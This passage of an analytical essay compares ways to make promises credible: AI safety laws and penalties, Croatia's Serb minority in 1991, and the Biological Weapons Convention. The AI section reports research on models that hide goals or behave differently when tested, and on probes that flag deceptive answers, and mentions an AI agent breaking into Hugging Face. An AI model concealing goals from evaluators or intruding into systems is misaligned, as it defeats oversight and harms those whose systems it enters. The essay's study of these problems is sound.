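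New York's RAISE Act is similar, because the governor had the legislature rewrite it to match California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the only provision that could have stopped a company whose framework was too lax.

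### A reason to promise less

If the state enforces whatever a company writes, the company's lawyers will want it to write less. Anthropic dealt with this openly by publishing a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and saying that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Two months later, it withdrew most of its promise to stop, which was in the voluntary policy.

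A company that writes its own rules can word them vaguely and later rely on the ambiguity, which can be as useful to it as keeping the document short. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

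SB 53 slightly limits a company's freedom to promise less. The company's safety framework must cover certain subjects, including risk thresholds, security and the use of outside evaluators, and if the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So a company can lower its standards, but it must do so publicly. The European approach is better protected against shrinking promises because the Act requires companies to reduce systemic risk whatever they promise. But companies have more room to argue about what that duty means, whereas a specific promise in a framework is easy to compare with what the company did.

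### Fines beside revenue

The two systems differ most in the size of their penalties. The table compares the largest possible fines with approximate revenue in 2025.

| Company | Revenue | EU maximum (3%) | Time to earn California's $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13 billion | $390 million | 40 minutes |
| Meta | $201 billion | $6 billion | 2.6 minutes |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | $403 billion | $12 billion | 1.3 minutes |

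Suppose a company of OpenAI's size could gain $200 million (an invented figure) by skipping a promised test and releasing a model a month early. California's fine wouldn't deter it even if the company was certain to pay. The European fine, at most $390 million, would deter it only if the chance of paying the maximum was above about 51% (200/390). At a 10% chance, the expected fine is $39 million.

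The power to withdraw a model matters more than the fine. If the company makes a fifth of its sales in Europe, losing them for half a year costs it another $1.3 billion (treating lost sales as lost profit, for simplicity). The chance of punishment then has to exceed only 200/1,690, or about 12%, to deter the company. For Alphabet, the fine alone would be enough if the chance of punishment exceeded about 1.7%. A fine based on total revenue therefore deters a large company with many other businesses much better than it deters a specialised AI company, even though the specialised company's model may be just as dangerous.

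California's fine still has some value, because a judgment against a developer would prove publicly that it had broken its safety framework, and customers, investors and other regulators could act on that. But the fine itself is too small to deter a company that doesn't care about those consequences.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

State officials got further with OpenAI by bargaining when it needed their cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI, which was controlled by a non-profit, wanted to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional company. Investors could have withheld billions of dollars if it failed. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. In October 2025 they agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

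The non-profit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. A safety committee of the non-profit can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

Some of these promises are easy to check. Anyone can see who chairs the committee and whether that person is also a company director. But the attorneys general can't tell whether a director voted for a risky release because of the share price, since he is unlikely to admit it. They would learn more by asking for the committee's decisions.

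Tallarita, a legal scholar who wrote about Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI before the 2025 agreements, observes that usually only state attorneys general can enforce the duties of a non-profit's board, and that they are too busy and understaffed to do it. He recommends giving outsiders the power and a strong incentive to enforce a company's mission. The 2025 agreements made the promises more precise but left enforcement to the same officials.

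During the negotiations, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave, and later promised the state that it would stay. Even if OpenAI had moved, California could have claimed authority over the charitable assets built up there, and SB 53 is meant to cover developers that do business in the state, wherever their offices are. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although almost all the farmers it affected were in other states. An AI company could challenge SB 53 on different grounds, but it would have trouble escaping the law by moving its offices to another state. It might escape some of the whistleblower protections, which are part of California's employment law and probably depend on where people work.

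### Overriding the states

A company that can't leave a state may be able to have the state's law removed. Under the American constitution, Congress can override state laws (pre-emption). In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but in July the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make one expensive to defend, and President Trump issued an order against state AI laws that December. He told the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and told agencies to consider withholding some federal money from states with laws they found onerous.

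There is a good case for a single national law, because fifty sets of rules would burden small developers more than large ones and the most serious risks cross state borders. A federal statute with inspections and large fines would improve on SB 53, but one that overrode the state laws and merely recommended good practice would return the companies to pledges. The signatories of the September accord said only that codifying its steps may make sense "over time".

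Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, and a sweeping override now looks less likely (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Binding rules without evidence

The European Commission could fine OpenAI hundreds of millions of dollars, but it had to learn about some of the incidents it supervises from newspapers. An open letter to European leaders, summarised by Uuk, argues that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, for instance about computing power and test results, and that the EU should build the capacity to check those declarations.

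Some claims are hard to check even with full cooperation. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of a model's behaviour can show that it has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks a hidden goal. A model that conceals the goal during the test produces the same results as a model that never had it. They also argue that SB 53 kept the ambitious claims of SB 1047 while dropping the outside checks. (They include civil penalties among the things it dropped, which isn't quite right, since SB 53 has much smaller ones.)

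They would add tests of what happens inside the model. In one experiment they cite, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught at least 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. That accuracy wouldn't be enough to prove a breach in court. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then in 100,000 answers the detector would catch about 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be false. The detector could still help an inspector decide where to look.

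An inspector needs access to the model for this. The AI Act lets the Commission demand it, but SB 53 gives California no comparable right. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) suggests that disclosure laws help when the problem is secrecy, as with a simple program that predicts reoffending. They help much less when the model recognises a test and behaves differently, because the company can then publish everything it knows and still mislead people. Rost rated only six cases, without other raters, and presents this as a hypothesis, but it fits the Commission's difficulty with companies that don't know what their own agents have done.

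For more ordinary breaches, binding law does produce evidence that a pledge wouldn't. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must keep the full versions for five years, and the attorney general could demand them in a lawsuit. METR had no right to demand the full version when Anthropic redacted its findings.

### Whether to legislate early

The best argument against early laws is that legislators don't yet know what to require. In 2024 Europe chose a threshold based on computing power, which it is already reviewing. It also had to postpone its rules for high-risk uses, which rewarded companies that had waited over those that had spent money to prepare on time. Detailed rules can also entrench today's leading companies, which can afford large legal departments, and can divert safety staff from dangers nobody has identified yet to paperwork that regulators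 understand.

These are serious drawbacks, and there is evidence for some of them, but they apply mostly to detailed technical requirements. Legislators can require companies to report incidents, keep records, protect whistleblowers and let inspectors in without knowing which danger will matter most. These duties also give legislators the information they need to write better rules later.

Waiting is also risky, because it gives the companies time to become stronger. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to control before anyone understands its effects, and hard to change once they are obvious and the economy depends on it. AI companies already have the money to campaign against regulation and an ally in the White House. If hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on a few models, a regulator that orders one of them off the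 market will immediately harm the country's own citizens. A company's threat to leave then becomes much more credible, even in a large market.

Early laws are also easier to correct than the critics suggest. The EU amended the AI Act within two years of its entry into force and kept its rules for the most capable models. Lawmakers had passed those rules without knowing that an AI agent would later break into Hugging Face. Without them, the Commission would have had to rely on OpenAI to provide information voluntarily.

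## A majority's promise to a minority: Croatia in 1991

A state can enforce a law against a company because it is stronger than the company. But when an ethnic majority controls the state and the state makes a promise to a minority, nobody inside the country is strong enough to enforce it. Croatia's Serbs faced this problem in 1990 and 1991, when Croatia was leaving Yugoslavia and its new leaders promised them equal rights. The Serbs could easily have seen whether the leaders kept that promise, since nobody can repeal a law or purge a police force in secret. However, they doubted they could do anything about a breach once Croatia had a proper army. Some of them rebelled before it had one, and the war that followed killed about 20,000 people.

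### The Serbs' position in the new state

Serbs made up about 12% of Croatia's 4.8 million people. As long as Croatia belonged to Yugoslavia, they shared a country with the much larger Serb population in neighboring republics. They also held a far larger share of Croatia's police jobs than their share of the population. In *Containing Fear*, Lake and Rothchild (1996) count an ethnic balance in the police or army among the safeguards that stop one group from using overwhelming force against another. Many Serb families had good reason to value that safeguard, because the fascist Croatian state of 1941 to 1945 had murdered hundreds of thousands of Serbs.

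In the spring of 1990 Franjo Tudjman's nationalist party won Croatia's first free elections, and the new government began replacing Serb police officers with Croats. Serb leaders around the town of Knin set up their own assembly in July. The UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, ICTY (2007), records that 97.7% of voters in a referendum among Serbs then backed Serb autonomy, and that on 21 December several municipalities proclaimed an autonomous region, the Krajina. The next day Croatia changed its constitution to define itself as the "national state of the Croatian nation" and of other peoples who were citizens. The previous constitution had also called Croatia the state of the Serbs in Croatia.

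Croatia's constitution promised minorities equality, and the independence referendum of May 1991 asked voters to approve a state that guaranteed Serbs cultural autonomy and full civil rights. In December 1991, when the war was well under way and Croatia wanted European recognition, parliament added self-government for districts where a minority made up most of the population. These assurances were written into law, but Croats controlled the courts and the police, and their parliament could change the laws.

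Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia, supported the Krajina Serbs with weapons, money and favourable television coverage. Croatia declared independence on 25 June 1991. By the end of the year the rebels and the Yugoslav army, which by then sided with them, held more than a quarter of the country.

### How a deal that both sides prefer can fail

In the 1990s the political scientist James Fearon used the case of Croatia's Serbs to show how such a war can start even if both sides would rather have a deal. In his model, the minority first decides whether to resist or accept the new state. If it accepts, the state grows stronger, and the majority then decides how much to give the minority. The minority can still resist then, but it is less likely to win.

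Suppose the stake, which includes land, jobs and control of the police, is worth 1. If the minority fights now, it wins with probability 0.4, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting whoever wins. War now is therefore worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the minority and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the majority. If the minority waits until the state is stronger, its probability of winning falls to 0.15.

| Outcome | Minority gets | Majority gets |
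|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The majority promises 0.35 and keeps its word | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| The majority breaks the promise and the minority gives in | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| War later | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Both sides would prefer a promise of 0.35 to the minority, if kept, to war now. But once the state is strong, the minority could get only 0.05 by fighting, so the majority would not need to give it more than that. The minority can foresee this, so it expects 0.05 from accepting the promise and 0.3 from war now, and it fights. War destroys 0.2 of the stake, which the two sides could have divided.

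Promising more doesn't help, because the majority would then gain even more by breaking the promise. Tudjman might have been sincere, but the Serbs also had to worry about the next government. They could punish a breach only by rebelling, and a rebellion would become less of a threat as the state grew stronger.

### Leaving the country instead of fighting

Suppose that members of the minority can emigrate, and that a new life elsewhere is worth 0.3 to them. They no longer need to fight now, because accepting the new state and leaving if it treats them badly is worth at least as much to them as war.

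However, this doesn't make the majority keep its promise. If the majority offers 0.05 and the minority leaves, the majority keeps the whole stake. To make the minority stay, the majority would have to give it 0.3, which is worthwhile only if the majority would otherwise lose more than 0.3 in taxes, skills or trade. A government that wants an ethnically uniform country may see the departure as a benefit. After Croatia retook the Krajina in 1995 and most of the Serbs there fled, the government let Croats move into their empty houses, which made it hard for the owners to return.

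The record fits this part of the model fairly well. About half of Croatia's Serbs lived outside the areas that rebelled, many of them in cities. Most of these Serbs did not take up arms, and many left instead. A Serb engineer in Zagreb could find work in Belgrade more easily than a farmer near Knin could find new land. But Serbs in Zagreb also had no realistic chance of seizing the city, so their restraint doesn't show that the option to leave kept them from fighting.

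### How large the shift has to be

In the example, even a small fall in the minority's odds, such as from 0.40 to 0.39, would lead to war because the minority would get slightly less by waiting. This implausible result comes from assuming that a strong majority will always take as much as it can.

Powell's (2006) *War as a Commitment Problem* gives a more general condition, based on the most that the side growing stronger could credibly promise. Once the majority is strong, it can get 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75 by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise that left it with less. That leaves at most 0.25 for the minority. War now is worth 0.3 to the minority, so it fights even if it expects to get the full 0.25 later. If the minority's odds of winning fell only to 0.25, the majority could credibly leave it up to 0.35, and the two sides might avoid war.

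In Powell's full model, the two sides divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, and B is the value today of all those benefits together. M₁ is what the rising side could secure for itself by fighting, M₂ is the same for the declining side, and d is again the weight they give to the future. Bargaining breaks down if

d × M₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is what the two groups save by not fighting. In the example, with a single stake and no discounting, the shift is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 and the saving is 1 − (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.2, so the condition holds.

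How fast the state grows strong matters because the majority can give the minority a generous share while the state is still weak. If the state takes thirty years to grow strong, the minority can collect that share for much of that time. If it takes one year, the majority can hand over very little before it loses its incentive to share.

Powell shows that the same condition explains wars over territory that is a source of military power, such as the Golan Heights. This applies to the Krajina too, since the railway from Zagreb to the Dalmatian coast runs through Knin. It applies even more to police stations and their weapons, because a minority that gives up its guns as part of a deal brings about the shift in power it feared.

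### Why most minorities do not fight

Fearon's argument can't by itself explain why war broke out in Croatia and not in most other places. Lake and Rothchild call commitment problems between ethnic groups "universal", so if these problems were enough to cause war, there would be far more wars. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 25 million ethnic Russians found themselves in new states that other groups controlled. Estonia and Latvia denied automatic citizenship to most of their ethnic Russians, who still didn't rebel.

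In 1996, Fearon and David Laitin pointed out that only a tiny fraction of neighbouring ethnic groups fight each other in any given year, and suggested two reasons. In some places, people take care to avoid quarrels with members of the other group because they fear that a quarrel between two individuals could turn into a feud between whole groups. In others, each group punishes its own members who cheat or attack outsiders. The victim's group leaves the punishment to the offender's group, which knows its own people better, so the dispute doesn't spread.

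This helps explain decades of mostly peaceful life in mixed villages, but it applies to everyday disputes, not to who will control the army. It also depends on leaders who want to restrain their own side. In the Krajina, armed men who attacked Croats could count on the local police, which their own leaders ran.

### Belgrade's support

The political scientist Erin Jenne argues that minorities respond more to an outside patron than to the majority. Their leaders demand more when a neighbouring state seems ready to back them, even if the majority has offered decent terms. When support fades, they moderate their demands, even if the majority treats them badly. One of her cases is the Hungarian minority in Vojvodina, in northern Serbia. They had reason to fear Milošević's government, but Hungary was not going to send troops, and they never took up arms.

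Jenne's argument fits quite well with Fearon's, although the two are often seen as rivals. Together they imply that a patron is most dangerous when its support is strong but may not last. Suppose that without Belgrade the Krajina Serbs would have had a 15% chance of winning in 1991 as well as later. Fighting at once would then have been worth 0.05, no more than waiting. Support from the Yugoslav army raised their chance to 40%, but only while it lasted. If that support had been permanent, their chance would never have fallen, and the Croats would have had to keep giving them at least 0.3.

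Belgrade's support turned out to be of this kind. Milošević had his own aims and treated the Krajina's leaders as subordinates. According to a news report carried by Global Policy Forum, when the Krajina's president, Milan Babić, fell out with him, Milošević pushed for his removal and Babić was removed in 1992. When the Croatian army retook most of the Krajina in a few days in August 1995, Serbia did not defend it.

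### Leaders and propaganda

Many accounts of the war put much more weight on its leaders than Fearon's model does, and the court record strongly supports them. The tribunal convicted Milan Martić, the Krajina's police chief and later its president, and named Milošević as a member of the same criminal enterprise. According to IWPR's *Serb Rebel Leader in Croatia Gets 35 Years*, the judges found that the enterprise aimed to create a new Serb-dominated state by forcibly removing most non-Serbs from about a third of Croatia. Fearon's model may explain why frightened people would join a rebellion, but it does not explain this aim, because a minority that only wants protection does not need to expel its neighbours.

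Babić admitted to making inflammatory speeches, helping to distribute weapons and asking the Yugoslav army for help (ICTY, 2004). He also testified that Martić was responsible for starting the war, according to IWPR's *Martic Provoked Croatian Conflict*, but Martić was an old political rival and Babić had his own reputation to consider.

It is less obvious why the propaganda worked. People don't usually go to war because a politician on television tells them their neighbours are dangerous. De Figueiredo and Weingast argue in *The Rationality of Fear* that ordinary Serbs couldn't tell who was causing the tension, and that some of the Croatian government's actions seemed to confirm what Milošević had been saying.

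Suppose a Serb in Knin thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the new government is dangerous. Life under a harmless government is worth 0.5 to him, life under a dangerous one −1, and war 0.3. Accepting the new state is worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35, which is more than war, so he accepts it. Then the government dismisses Serb police officers. If a dangerous government would do this nine times in ten and a harmless but nationalist one three times in ten, his estimate of the danger rises to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. Accepting is now worth 0.125, which is less than war, so he prefers to fight, although he still thinks the government is probably harmless.

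Propaganda and the commitment problem made each other worse. Milošević's warnings would have had less effect if Croatia had left the Serb police in place. If the Serbs had been confident they could defend themselves in five years, they could have waited to see whether the warnings were true.

A leader may also want a war that is bad for his own people. Powell models this with two factions that can't commit to sharing power. Suppose war is worth 0.3 to the minority as a whole and peace is worth 0.35. The minority's leader gets 80% of whatever it has if he stays in power and 20% if he doesn't. If his chance of staying in power is 90% after a victory and 25% after a peace deal, his expected share is 74% after a victory and 35% after a deal. He can then expect 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.22 from war and 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.12 from peace, so he chooses war, though his people would be better off with the deal.

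### The offer of 1995

By 1995 the balance of power had shifted against the Krajina Serbs. In January, foreign diplomats offered them a plan for very broad autonomy inside Croatia, with their own parliament and police in the areas where they had been a majority. Their leaders refused even to discuss it. Seven months later the Croatian army attacked, and between 150,000 and 200,000 Serbs fled.

The Frankfurt peace research institute HSFK studied this refusal using the minutes of the Krajina's institutions, and argues that the rational explanations for it seem plausible at first but fail one by one as events unfold. Fearon's model doesn't explain it well either, because a minority with poor odds should accept even a poor offer, and this offer was good. The leaders may have expected Serbia to save them, or may have cared mostly about keeping their positions.

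Their distrust of Croatia had some basis, though. In September 1995, a month after its victory, Croatia suspended the self-government provisions it had passed in 1991. Fearon's model predicts that a majority will do this once it is strong. Critics can fairly reply that four years of war had changed Croatian attitudes, and that a peaceful Serb minority might have kept its rights.

### Power-sharing and autonomy

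Elections alone offer a small minority little protection. Where people vote along ethnic lines, a party that represents the majority can dominate the others more or less permanently (Horowitz 2014). One response is to guarantee each group a share of government posts and a veto over sensitive matters. Another is to design elections so that politicians need votes from other groups. Vetoes protect minorities more strongly, but they can paralyse a government, and a majority as large as the Croats, who made up 78% of the population, has little reason to grant them. Lake and Rothchild mention that a minority can also be protected by controlling something the majority needs. White South Africans and Chinese Malaysians had this protection through their role in the economy, while the Krajina was one of the poorer parts of Croatia.

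It is hard to measure how well power-sharing works, because governments choose when to offer it. If they mostly offer it to groups that are close to rebelling, it will seem to fail more often than it does. If they exclude the most dangerous groups for fear of a coup, it will seem to work better than it does. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* builds both possibilities into its statistical model, in which the choice depends on how threatening the group is and whether the government can offer credible guarantees.

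Autonomy gives the minority its own government in one region, but the central government can take it back. *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (Fearon 2004) models a government whose strength fluctuates. In most periods it is strong and can set the terms. Occasionally a coup, an economic crisis or the collapse of a regime weakens it, and a region can rebel only then. A weak government would promise autonomy to avoid a war, but everyone knows that it will recover and could then take the autonomy back.

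The result depends on how often the government is weak. Suppose permanent full control of the region is worth 10 today (1 per period, with a discount factor of d = 0.9). In each period of war, either side has a one-in-ten chance of winning outright, and each side's gains and losses from the fighting itself cancel out. If the government is weak in one period out of five, it can expect about 4.5 if it takes back the region's autonomy and faces later rebellions, and the rebels can expect about 4.1 if they fight while it is weak. These add up to less than 10, so there is a division of power that both would keep to. If the government is weak in only one period out of twenty, it can expect about 7.7 and the rebels about 3.6. These add up to more than 10, so no peaceful arrangement can hold.

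A more stable government can therefore find it harder to make a credible promise, because it has less to fear from the next rebellion. Offering more autonomy doesn't always solve this, since a government that has given up more power gains more by taking it back.

Fearon also compared 128 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. The longest included wars in which the state had helped settlers from the majority move onto a minority's land. Their median length was about 23 years, compared with about 6 for the rest. He suggests that both sides in such a war know the government will soon come under pressure on the settlers' behalf to break any deal. The wars in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union were short, with a median of 2.3 years, probably because strong patrons helped the rebels win early against weak new states. This fits Croatia in 1991 well. But Fearon found these categories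 by sorting the wars by length and looking for patterns, so the same data can't also test his explanation, which he calls a conjecture.

*Divided We Stand* argues that a central government is less able to reassure minority regions if one large region dominates the federation. By this logic, the government's promises should be more credible if the federation splits its largest group among several regions.

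States can also agree in advance on how a member may leave. Huysmans and Crombez (2016) find in *I am leaving EU* that fixed penalties for leaving can make everyone better off by preventing wars of secession. Yugoslavia's constitution mentioned a right to secede but had no procedure for it. A procedure might have made the break-up calmer, but it would have helped Croatia's Serbs only if it had also covered minorities inside the republics that left.

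### Guarantees from outside

If nobody inside a country can enforce the promise, an outsider may have to. Walter, in *Committing to Peace*, argues that the hardest part of ending a civil war is designing credible guarantees for the agreement, rather than settling the original grievances. The negotiations she studied almost always failed unless a third party stepped in to enforce the terms. She argues that this is because a settlement usually requires rebels to disarm, and nobody wants to disarm first. Fearon doubts that disarmament is always necessary, since rebels could keep their weapons and agree not to use them. Outsiders may also prefer to guarantee agreements that were likely to last anyway, which would make their guarantees look more effective than they are.

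Croatia's Serbs got two UN guarantees, a bad one in the Krajina and a fairly good one in Eastern Slavonia. The peacekeepers who arrived in the Krajina in 1992 had neither the strength nor the orders to stop an army, and they didn't stop Croatia's in 1995. Lake and Rothchild warned that an intervention that people expect to fade may be worse than none, because a minority may lower its guard while the foreigners are there. In Eastern Slavonia, the last area that Serbs held, the UN governed the region itself for two years from January 1996, with about 5,000 troops, and then handed it back to Croatia. This guarantee prevented a battle, but many Serbs still left afterwards.

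Guarantors can also use money and membership instead of soldiers. In *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order*, Fearon recommends that other states use "carrots and sticks" when a government mistreats its minorities. Croatia wanted to join the European Union, which demanded better protection for minorities and the return of refugees. Croatia's parliament passed a new minority rights law in 2002 and now reserves three seats for Serbs. The prospect of membership gave Croatia a reason to treat Serbs well that didn't depend on their strength. But this incentive was strongest before Croatia joined in 2013, and it came too late for most of the people it was meant to protect. Serbs made up about 3% of Croatia's population in the 2021 census.

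## A binding ban without inspection: the Biological Weapons Convention

Croatia's Serbs could see whether the government kept its promises but couldn't enforce them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has almost the opposite defect, because it legally binds its 189 member countries to do without a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and signed it, while secretly building the world's largest biological weapons programme.

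### The American renunciation of 1969

The convention grew out of a pledge President Nixon made on 25 November 1969. He announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, limit its research to defences such as vaccines, and dispose of its stocks. No treaty required this, and the Soviet Union had offered nothing in return.

Nixon's government thought the pledge was safe because germs added little to a nuclear arsenal, so the United States would gain little by breaking it. Germs take days to make anyone ill, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and an enemy who used them against Americans could expect a nuclear reply. American tests over the Pacific had suggested that germs could work across large areas. But the weapons were also cheap, and the more the United States developed them, the more it would teach poorer countries how to threaten a superpower.

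American and foreign journalists watched the army destroy its stocks in 1971 and 1972, but they couldn't see whether it had kept anything elsewhere.

### What the treaty forbids, and how to complain

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and its draft covered research and included on-site checks. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the two countries removed the coverage of research and the on-site checks.

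The convention bars its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or keeping germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bars them from having weapons designed to deliver such germs or toxins. It does not list forbidden germs, because a laboratory that makes anthrax vaccine needs anthrax. Whether the laboratory's anthrax is legal depends on how much it has and what the anthrax is for.

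A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council and submit its evidence. Members promise to cooperate with any investigation the council starts, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. But any of the council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, so the Soviet Union could have blocked an investigation of itself. The treaty legally binds those five countries, but no institution can penalize them without their consent. The accuser is also expected to provide evidence that it may only be able to get from an investigation.

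Russia tried this in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running illegal laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry. Three members voted against and ten abstained, so the proposal failed without anyone needing a veto.

A member can leave the convention by giving three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council and explaining which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Nobody has to approve the explanation, but no country has ever left.

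### The Soviet programme

The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty. Leitenberg, who co-wrote the standard history of the programme, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some belonged to the defence, agriculture and health ministries, and others to Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready to produce thousands of tons of germs within a year if a major war seemed likely. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. Its bombers could have carried them to Alaska but not to the rest of the mainland United States, so the likely targets were Europe and China.

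Some people pushed for this for reasons that had little to do with war. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes the role of Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet genetics was far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed it and backed the crank agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He supposedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing germ programme and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons made it pointless.

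### The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies blamed a leak from a military laboratory in the city.

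Outsiders knew there had been an outbreak, but for years they couldn't establish its cause. Even Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised Nixon's government against germ weapons, found the Soviet explanation of bad meat plausible in the 1980s. He could investigate on site only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran south from the military site to the edge of the city, and farm animals had died farther along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, and bad meat was unlikely to have spread in that pattern. Workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it.

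Even this finding didn't quite prove a breach of the treaty. Meselson's team estimated that the leak released between a few milligrams and a gram of spores, an amount that a vaccine laboratory could legally hold. It took an insider's account of the programme to show that the site made anthrax for weapons.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main institutes in the Soviet biological weapons programme, disclosed the programme after he defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close it. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show he knew about it. Neither the United States nor Britain took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would have vetoed it. They probably also didn't want to weaken Gorbachev while negotiating with him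 over Germany.

President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, and Russia promised to let American and British visitors into its military laboratories. Talks about the visits lasted until 1996 and failed. Visitors got into many of the civilian sites through Western aid for converting them, but the three main military laboratories were still closed to them when Zilinskas wrote in 2016. By then Russia had also withdrawn its admission and was claiming the Soviet Union had done only defensive research.

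### Did Moscow believe the American pledge?

Perhaps the Soviet leaders cheated because they thought the Americans were cheating too. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured an American germ-weapons site that was becoming a cancer laboratory, and complained that his visit was superficial. The Soviet weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed all remembered KGB briefings about a continuing American programme, though some had dismissed them as crude propaganda.

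American intelligence had made the problem worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent told the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its germ weapons program. The White House and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971 and stopped it by the middle of the year, shortly before the Soviet leadership approved the expansion of the Soviet germ weapons program.

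An example with invented numbers shows why Nixon's gesture might not have persuaded a suspicious analyst in Moscow. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the Americans will keep a secret programme. An honest government would certainly destroy its old stocks, but a dishonest one might have an 80% chance of doing so, since this would be good cover. After watching the destruction, he should lower his estimate only to 0.4/0.9, or 44%. Then a double agent reports a secret programme. If such a report is three times as likely when the programme exists as when it doesn't, his estimate should rise to 71%. The pledge was both safe to make and a weak signal because a nuclear power gave up little by destroying its biological weapons.

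It is much less certain that this kind of reasoning drove the Soviet decision. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the two historians suggest in their book that the deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Leitenberg was firmer in 2014, concluding from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision. He adds that the Central Committee papers he has seen never mention it, and that Soviet intelligence never found a site for the supposed American work.

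None of this evidence is strong. The papers date from 1986 to 1992, so what they leave out is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971, and the documents from that time are still secret. The scientists who remembered the briefings lacked the clearance to know why the leadership had acted. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known that the Americans had stopped, but had reason to exaggerate the threat because doing so brought in money for weapons. Probably, many people in the programme sincerely believed the Americans had one too, while those who decided to expand the programme had other reasons and found the belief useful.

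### Why cheat when leaving is allowed?

The Soviet Union could have refused to sign the treaty, or left it later with three months' notice. Either choice would have given its enemies reason to prepare vaccines and perhaps restart their own programmes. It would also have damaged relations with the United States just as Brezhnev was trying to obtain American credit, grain and technology.

Suppose that complying with the convention is worth 0 to a government, and having secret biological weapons is worth 10. Leaving openly is worth −2, because rivals respond and trade suffers. Cheating and being exposed is worth −5, because the government has also been caught lying. If the chance of exposure is q, cheating is worth 10(1 − q) − 5q, or 10 − 15q, on average. Cheating is therefore better than complying when q is below two thirds, and leaving is never the best choice because complying is always worth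 more.

These numbers probably set the penalty for cheating too high. When Pasechnik exposed the programme, the Soviet Union faced a series of private protests but no formal penalty.

A weapon that nobody knows about can't deter anyone, but that mattered little to the Soviet Union, which had nuclear weapons for deterrence. The main thing biological weapons could add was surprise, which the Soviet Union would have lost by openly leaving the convention.

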